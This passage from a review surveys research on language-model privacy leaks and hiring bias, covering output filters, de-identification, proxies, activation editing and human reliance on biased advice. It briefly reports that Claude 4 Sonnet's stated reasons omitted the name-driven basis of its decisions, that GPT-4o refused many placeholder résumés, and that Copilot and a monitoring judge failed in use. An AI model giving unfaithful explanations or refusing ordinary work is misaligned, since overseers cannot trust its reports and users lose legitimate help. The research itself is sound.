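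*Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) identifies weak access controls and the retrieval of too many documents as two reasons why attackers can extract medical collections through repeated questions. It also warns that an assistant shared by several users can carry one patient's information into another patient's session if the system does not keep sessions apart. Experiments that measure leak rates with and without access checks are hard to find.

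An access check can also make answers worse by hiding information that the task requires, such as an allergy recorded in a restricted note. Because the check works on whole documents or fields, it cannot separate a patient's symptoms from a remark about a friend in the same transcript. Permission to read a document also does not make it right to pass on its contents. A doctor may read a patient's whole record, but an email to the patient's employer should contain very little of it.

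Instructions to protect privacy, a second editing step and fine-tuning on discreet answers each reduced leaks in tests on clinical notes and medical questions, but none eliminated them.

### Filters and checking models

An output filter checks a model's output and blocks or edits it before the user sees it. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder et al., 2026) compares several filters on models that write out their reasoning before answering. This reasoning can repeat private details that the final answer omits, and a company may show it to users or log it.

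In one experiment, researchers gave six models invented personal details of 11 kinds, from names to credit card numbers, then asked the models for those details. They counted any repetition of a detail as a leak. The models leaked in 52.3% of tests when asked plainly and in 86.3% when asked to reason step by step. Both rates are high because the prompts asked directly for the private details. The step-by-step prompt also asked for a structured answer, so the reasoning may not explain the whole increase.

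| Filter | Leaks caught | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed rules | 41% | 0.63 |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 32% | 0.31 |
| GLiNER2, an entity detector | 56% | 0.84 |
| o4-mini as a judge | 49% | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus as a judge | 85% | 0.74 |

Claude Opus caught the most leaks, but GLiNER2 had the best weighted score because it missed fewer of the most serious ones. Social security and credit card numbers count nine times as much as names in that score, so these two kinds of detail make up almost half of the total. A hospital that cared more about names than card numbers might rank the filters differently.

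The best filter also depended on which model's outputs it was checking. Claude Opus, used as a filter, had a nearly perfect weighted score on outputs from Llama 3.3. On outputs from DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the longest answers, Claude Opus's score dropped to 0.26, while the fixed rules scored 0.64 and GLiNER2 0.62. An organisation that changes its main model would therefore need to test its filter again.

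Fixed rules take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they depend on formatting. Ahrend and colleagues identified phone numbers by their plus sign, so their rule would miss a local number written without one. Filters that catch more can also block legitimate work. The financial guardrail, for example, flagged a third of ordinary business questions.

### Why filters miss an implied diagnosis

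Suppose an assistant writes to a patient's employer, "He takes Biktarvy every morning and is fit to travel." Biktarvy is a treatment for HIV. The employer already knows who the message is about, so the drug's name reveals the diagnosis. A filter for names, dates and numbers would miss this, and so would a search for "HIV".

Adding drug names to the filter would catch this message, but it would also flag every prescription and medication list. Many drugs have several uses. Some HIV drugs also help to prevent infection, for instance, so a reader could wrongly conclude that a patient has HIV, and the patient would still suffer. The filter needs to account for what a drug suggests about the patient, who will read the message, and whether that person needs the information.

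A language model can take all of this into account. *Context-Aware Classification and Grading of Sensitive Information in Online Conversational Health Data* (2026) cites work showing that models can infer sensitive attributes that a text never states, and a checking model could use the same ability to spot text that hints at them. But the filter scores in the table do not show how well this would work, because Ahrend and colleagues counted only details that the model repeated directly. Fujita and colleagues did include implied details in their tests, and even strong judges were unreliable at spotting violations.

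### Safeguards in working use

Almost all of these measurements come from experiments. Of the safeguards, de-identification has the clearest record of use in practice. *A new paradigm for accelerating clinical data science at Stanford Medicine* (2020) describes a system that removes identifiers from hospital records before researchers receive them. The system removes as many identifiers as possible, even if it sometimes deletes harmless text, and replaces some identifiers with realistic substitutes.

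Replacing real names with invented ones gives some protection when the software misses a name. Suppose a set of notes contains 100 names and the software finds 97. If it replaces them with blanks, the three that remain are obviously real. If it replaces them with invented names, a reader who picks a name at random has a 3% chance of choosing a real one. This does not help if the reader already knows the patient's name and searches for it.

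The Stanford description shows that a hospital can run de-identification as a routine service, but it does not measure how many identifiers the service misses. Published leak rates from before and after any safeguard was introduced are hard to find for working clinics, banks or law firms.

Failures in other deployed systems are a reason for caution. Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised confidential emails despite rules meant to stop it, and the judge model monitoring a commercial transaction system missed every defect in one batch. An organisation that relied on a similar judge to watch for leaks would learn of missed leaks only by having people check some of the outputs the judge had passed.

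## Experiments on reducing discriminatory recommendations

An employer whose screening model scores women higher than men with the same résumé has four main options. It can hide the applicant's name, instruct the model to ignore it, change the model, or have a person make the final choice. Most experiments on these remedies study hiring, where researchers can easily change the name on a résumé and keep everything else the same.

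### Instructing the model or removing the name

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared the two simplest remedies in a Japanese setting. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite 60 real American résumés from finance and healthcare in the standard Japanese format. Each résumé appeared under 12 men's names and 12 women's names, always with the surname Sato. Five models then scored the applicants from 1 to 10 for jobs such as finance manager, secretary, doctor and nurse.

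In the second condition, the prompt told the model to disregard the applicant's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. In the third, software replaced the name with a placeholder.

| Condition | Models | Women's lead, in points out of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Name shown | 5 | 0.162 |
| Name shown, with the instruction | 5 | 0.137 |
| Name removed | 4 | about 0.004 |

The baseline gap favours women, as most of Gao and colleagues' results do. It is small, equivalent to one extra point for about one woman in six, and was significant for every model except Llama 3.3.

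Hoffstedde and colleagues conclude that the instruction did not meaningfully reduce the gap. Their estimate of its effect ranges from a 0.068-point reduction in the gap to a 0.021-point increase, so the instruction did not remove the gap but could have reduced it by up to 40%. They also tested only one wording. In the mortgage experiment, a single sentence removed the gap in approvals but not in interest rates, so an instruction that works for one decision may not work for another.

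Removing the names eliminated the gap, which was inevitable because each pair of applicants shared one résumé, so their prompts became identical. (The models still gave the two copies different scores 17% of the time, but neither sex benefited.) The result confirms that the models were reacting to the name, but the experiment didn't test résumés that men and women had written about their own lives, which may contain other signs of gender.

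Removing names had almost no effect on the average score, so there is no sign that it made the models harsher or more lenient. But it led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests containing the placeholder, so that model had to be left out of the comparison. A plain label such as "Candidate 17" might have prevented the refusals, but Hoffstedde and colleagues did not try one.

### What a résumé reveals without a name

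A proxy is information that stands in for an attribute someone has removed. A women's college or a fraternity reveals an applicant's likely sex, and a hobby can too. Even the choice between two synonyms can be a proxy.

Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, studied word choice in German résumés written by language models. They combined 30 anonymous profiles from a job-matching company with 40 names (ten German male, ten German female, ten Turkish male and ten Turkish female). Each model wrote a résumé for each of the 1,200 combinations. The researchers then deleted the names and contact details and replaced gendered job titles with a shared form. They trained a simple program to predict the sex and ethnicity indicated by the original name from the remaining words, and tested it on profiles it had not seen. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

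| Model that wrote the résumés | Sex predicted correctly | Ethnicity predicted correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 68.7% | 56.6% |

The most reliable clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. GPT-4o-mini tended to write *Fachmann*, literally "specialist man", for men. The clean-up merged *Fachmann* with its feminine form, *Fachfrau*, but not with *Fachkraft*, so the résumés still differed in whether they used a gendered or a neutral word. Merging all three would remove that clue. However, the program used about seven words on average for Gemini's résumés and might still do well with the others.

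A better solution is to leave the name out when asking a model to write the résumé, as Leininger and colleagues suggest. The applicants' qualifications were the same, so the differences in wording came from the names, and leaving the names out removes that cause.

These results do not show that a screening model would treat the applicants differently. The prediction program was trained only to predict gender, using hundreds of labelled examples. A model screening for good accountants may give *Fachkraft* and *Fachmann* the same score. Leininger and colleagues make this distinction and did not test hiring decisions. A researcher could test whether the wording matters by swapping the two words in otherwise identical résumés and comparing the scores.

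The near-chance results for ethnicity are also limited in scope because applicants with German and Turkish names had the same profiles. Their résumés therefore lacked most of the details that would distinguish them in real life, such as a school in Ankara or years of volunteering at a mosque.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) measured hiring decisions using résumés they wrote for jobs in Singapore. They wrote 100 résumés without names, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. For example, a man's résumé might list building computers as a hobby, and a woman's might list baking.

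Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from the full set of details, with an F1 score of 0.97, but only because of the languages; without them, the score fell to 0.13. Identifying gender depended on the other details. The F1 score for gender was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering as well, and 0.98 with hobbies too.

The 18 models in the study also favoured some groups. Chinese men ranked highest on average, whether the models compared two résumés or scored each one separately. Indian applicants did worst in the direct comparisons, and Malay women in the separate scores. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged about six percentage points. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably narrow the gap, which rose slightly to an average of seven points.

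Some of these details could be relevant to a job. A robotics club may suggest technical skill, and an employer in Singapore might value Mandarin without listing it as a requirement. Tan and colleagues excluded jobs that required a specific language, and when they changed only the language, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models. They also chose strongly stereotyped details, so the gaps show that models can react to proxies but do not measure how much real applicants lose.

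An employer could delete languages and hobbies along with names. This would remove the clues that Tan and colleagues added, but it would also hide a translator's main qualification.

### When hiding sex or age harms a patient

Hiding an attribute is riskier in medicine because the correct advice may depend on it. For example, doctors estimate kidney function from a patient's blood creatinine level, age and sex. A creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dL gives an estimate of about 83 for a 30-year-old man and about 46 for an 80-year-old woman. The man's estimate is usually no cause for concern, but the woman's suggests kidney disease if it persists, and she may need a lower dose of some drugs. A model that receives the blood result without age and sex would give both patients the same advice. It would pass a paired test, but the woman could receive too high a dose.

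A hospital could instead hide an attribute only when it should not affect the decision. A system that sorts appointment requests by urgency may need a patient's age but not their name or income. Proxies would still be a problem, since a list of medications or past operations often reveals a patient's sex.

### Realistic details and the return of bias

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first ran a test in which instructions not to discriminate seemed to work. They gave models about 110 real IT résumés under names that suggested Black or White men or women, along with one of four such instructions. The models answered yes or no to whether the candidate should get an interview, and the racial gaps were close to zero.

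Karvonen and Marks then made the prompt more like one an employer might write by adding a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and, for Meta, the job's locations. Gaps in interview rates appeared despite the same four instructions, always in favour of Black applicants. The table gives these gaps, averaged over the four instructions. Negative numbers mean the model favoured Black applicants. The last column gives the gap after they edited the model's internal representations of race and gender.

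| Model | Simple prompt, points | Meta details added, points | Meta details, edited model, points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Small 24B | −1.9 | −11.6 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | +0.7 | −10.3 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | −0.5 | −3.8 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 |

Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity statements on Meta's careers page caused the gaps. When they repeated the test without these statements on GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gaps of similar size remained.

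The models' acceptance rates probably explain part of this. With the simple prompt, the four models in the table accepted between 86% and 95% of applicants, which left few close decisions that a name could change. With the Meta details, Mistral accepted 40% and Gemma-3 12B accepted 54%, and these two models had the largest gaps. Gemini fit the same pattern, accepting about half the applicants for Meta and favouring Black applicants by about eight points. When it had to write a short explanation first, it accepted 87% and the gap almost vanished. When the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates, Gemini accepted 47% and the gap returned to about seven points. An instruction can therefore appear to reduce discrimination in a test where the model accepts almost every applicant.

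### Editing the model's internal directions

A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates. Karvonen and Marks collected these lists while the model read invented cases about Black and White people, then averaged them for each group. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction associated with race. They found a direction for gender the same way.

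Let *u* be one of these directions, scaled to length 1, and let *v* be the list of numbers for a piece of an applicant's résumé. The product ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far *v* lies along the direction. If *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages, the edit is

*v′* = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

For example, if cases about White people average 2 along the direction and cases about Black people average 6, then *b* is 4. The edit sets every applicant's value along the direction to 4 and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit in every layer while the model processed the résumé and produced its decision.

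The edit also reduced bias when the applicant's college served as a proxy for race. In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed names and made the applicant a member of a college alumni group, a detail that redaction software would have left in place. Before the edit, Mistral favoured alumni of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over alumni of Georgetown and Emory by 7.6 points. After the edit, it favoured Georgetown and Emory alumni by 1.0 point.

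The edit failed in some cases that the averages don't show. Under one of the four instructions, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 3.6 points before the edit and by 5.4 points after it. An employer would use only one instruction, so it would need to test that exact prompt.

The edit also changed some models' overall acceptance rates. Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White applicants and 59% of Black applicants for Meta before the edit, and 67% of all applicants after it. Mistral's rates fell from 34% for White applicants and 45% for Black applicants to 33% overall, so the gap closed mainly because it rejected more Black applicants. Correcting bias alone would not move the overall rate outside the range of the two original rates, although Karvonen and Marks attribute most of these changes to bias correction.

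After the edit, Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, and the other models lost about one point or less. These drops are modest, but MMLU does not measure whether a model picks good IT staff. The edit also requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model cannot make it, although the developer could.

### Training on paired cases

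Developers can also train a model to treat matched cases alike. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tried this at Meta with a small four-billion-parameter model. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, and trained only on pairs where it should not. This avoids the main problem with hiding such details, because the model can still use a patient's sex when it matters.

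Reinforcement learning is the usual way to make a model more helpful. The model writes several answers, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Demir and colleagues found that this training widened demographic gaps even as the answers improved. One reason is that the reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a White person or a man.

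Their most successful method compares answers under the same prompt. Take a prompt about a woman and a matching one about a man. The model answers both, and a program changes "he" to "she" and so on in the man's answers. The reward model then scores both sets of answers as replies to the woman's prompt. If the average scores are *m* and *m′*, training adds a penalty of

½(*m* − *m′*)²

and a second penalty from the same comparison under the man's prompt. If the woman's own answers average 6 and the man's reworded answers average 8, the first penalty is 2. Both sets face the same prompt, so a reward model that simply scores everything lower for women does not distort the comparison.

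This method produced the most even-handed written answers, according to three language models acting as judges, and kept most of the gain in helpfulness. But Demir and colleagues report that their four methods only slowed the growth of demographic gaps during training. The model they started with had almost no gap, though it was also not very helpful.

Another of their methods trained the model to choose the same next word for both prompts. The trained model did well on tests with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers, including decisions such as whether to approve a loan. But in longer answers, it inserted short remarks about the person's race or gender, and the two answers became less alike as they went on.

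### How closely people follow biased advice

Employers often rely on human review as the final safeguard. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

A reviewer who sees only one of a model's explanations may have no way of noticing bias, because each explanation would look reasonable on its own. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. The model recommended an interview for "Tamika Williams", citing a long military IT career, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same career, partly for lacking experience at modern technology companies.

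In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how reviewers respond to biased advice. They recruited 528 people in the United States and gave them four minutes to choose three of five applicants for an interview. Two applicants were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good résumés. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which someone chose him. In each remaining trial, the participant therefore had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

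The researchers simulated the advice, which let them control its bias. They based the moderate level of bias on three real résumé-matching models. The table shows how often White men received more recommendations than the other group, and how often they received more picks.

| Advice | High-paid jobs: advice | High-paid jobs: people | Low-paid jobs: advice | Low-paid jobs: people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
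| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Balanced | – | 48.8% | – | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for White men | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias against White men | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Only White men | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| No White men | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the advice was moderately biased, people's choices matched its bias so closely that any differences could be due to chance. When it was completely one-sided, they resisted slightly. Even then, for high-paid jobs, the 90.4% figure means that a White applicant had a 95% chance of an interview, compared with 55% for an equally qualified applicant from the other group, which is an impact ratio of 0.58. Without advice, each had about a 75% chance.

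Because the four main applicants were equally good, participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse applicant. They had to favour one group, and the advice gave them an easy way to choose. They might have resisted more if the model had recommended someone clearly worse, or if they had been recruiters who would have to work with the person they hired. The experiment is still a fair test of close decisions, and Karvonen and Marks' results suggest that models are also most biased in such decisions.

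Rating the advice as poor only partly protected participants from its influence. In some conditions they still moved a long way towards it, especially when it favoured non-White applicants for high-paid jobs.

The University of Washington also reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly they link racial groups with high or low status. The evidence is weak because, although Wilson and colleagues found that the order of the tasks mattered overall, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. For low-paid jobs, the change was that participants chose Asian applicants less often, which an employer might not consider an improvement.

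### Passing one fairness test and failing another

Whether a remedy works can depend on the measure. In Tan and colleagues' study, all versions of a résumé had the same qualifications and should have tied for the top score. On average, groups received the top score for only about 30% of the jobs, but the best and worst groups differed by only about six percentage points. An audit that compared groups would find this small gap but miss the many equally qualified applicants left off a shortlist because of a hobby or a language.

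The opposite can also happen. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a model selects everyone with at least five years of experience. Sixty men and 40 women qualify. Another 10 men and 20 women have exactly four years. The table compares this rule with two alternatives. For the paired test, the researcher submits each of the 200 résumés once as a man's and once as a woman's.

| Rule | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Pairs with different answers |
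|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five years for everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 0% |
| Five years for men, four for women | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 15% |
| Four years for everyone | 70 | 60 | 0.86 | 0% |

The first rule passes the paired test perfectly because the applicant's sex has no effect on any answer, but it fails the four-fifths test. Hiding names, adding an instruction, editing the model or training it on pairs would not help, since there is no effect of sex to remove. The second rule equalises the selection rates by treating the two applicants differently in 30 otherwise identical pairs, always in the woman's favour. American law has prohibited different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests since 1991.

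The third rule passes both fairness tests, but it makes sense only if people with four years of experience can do the job. Neither test measures that, so the employer would have to learn it from the work of people it has already hired.
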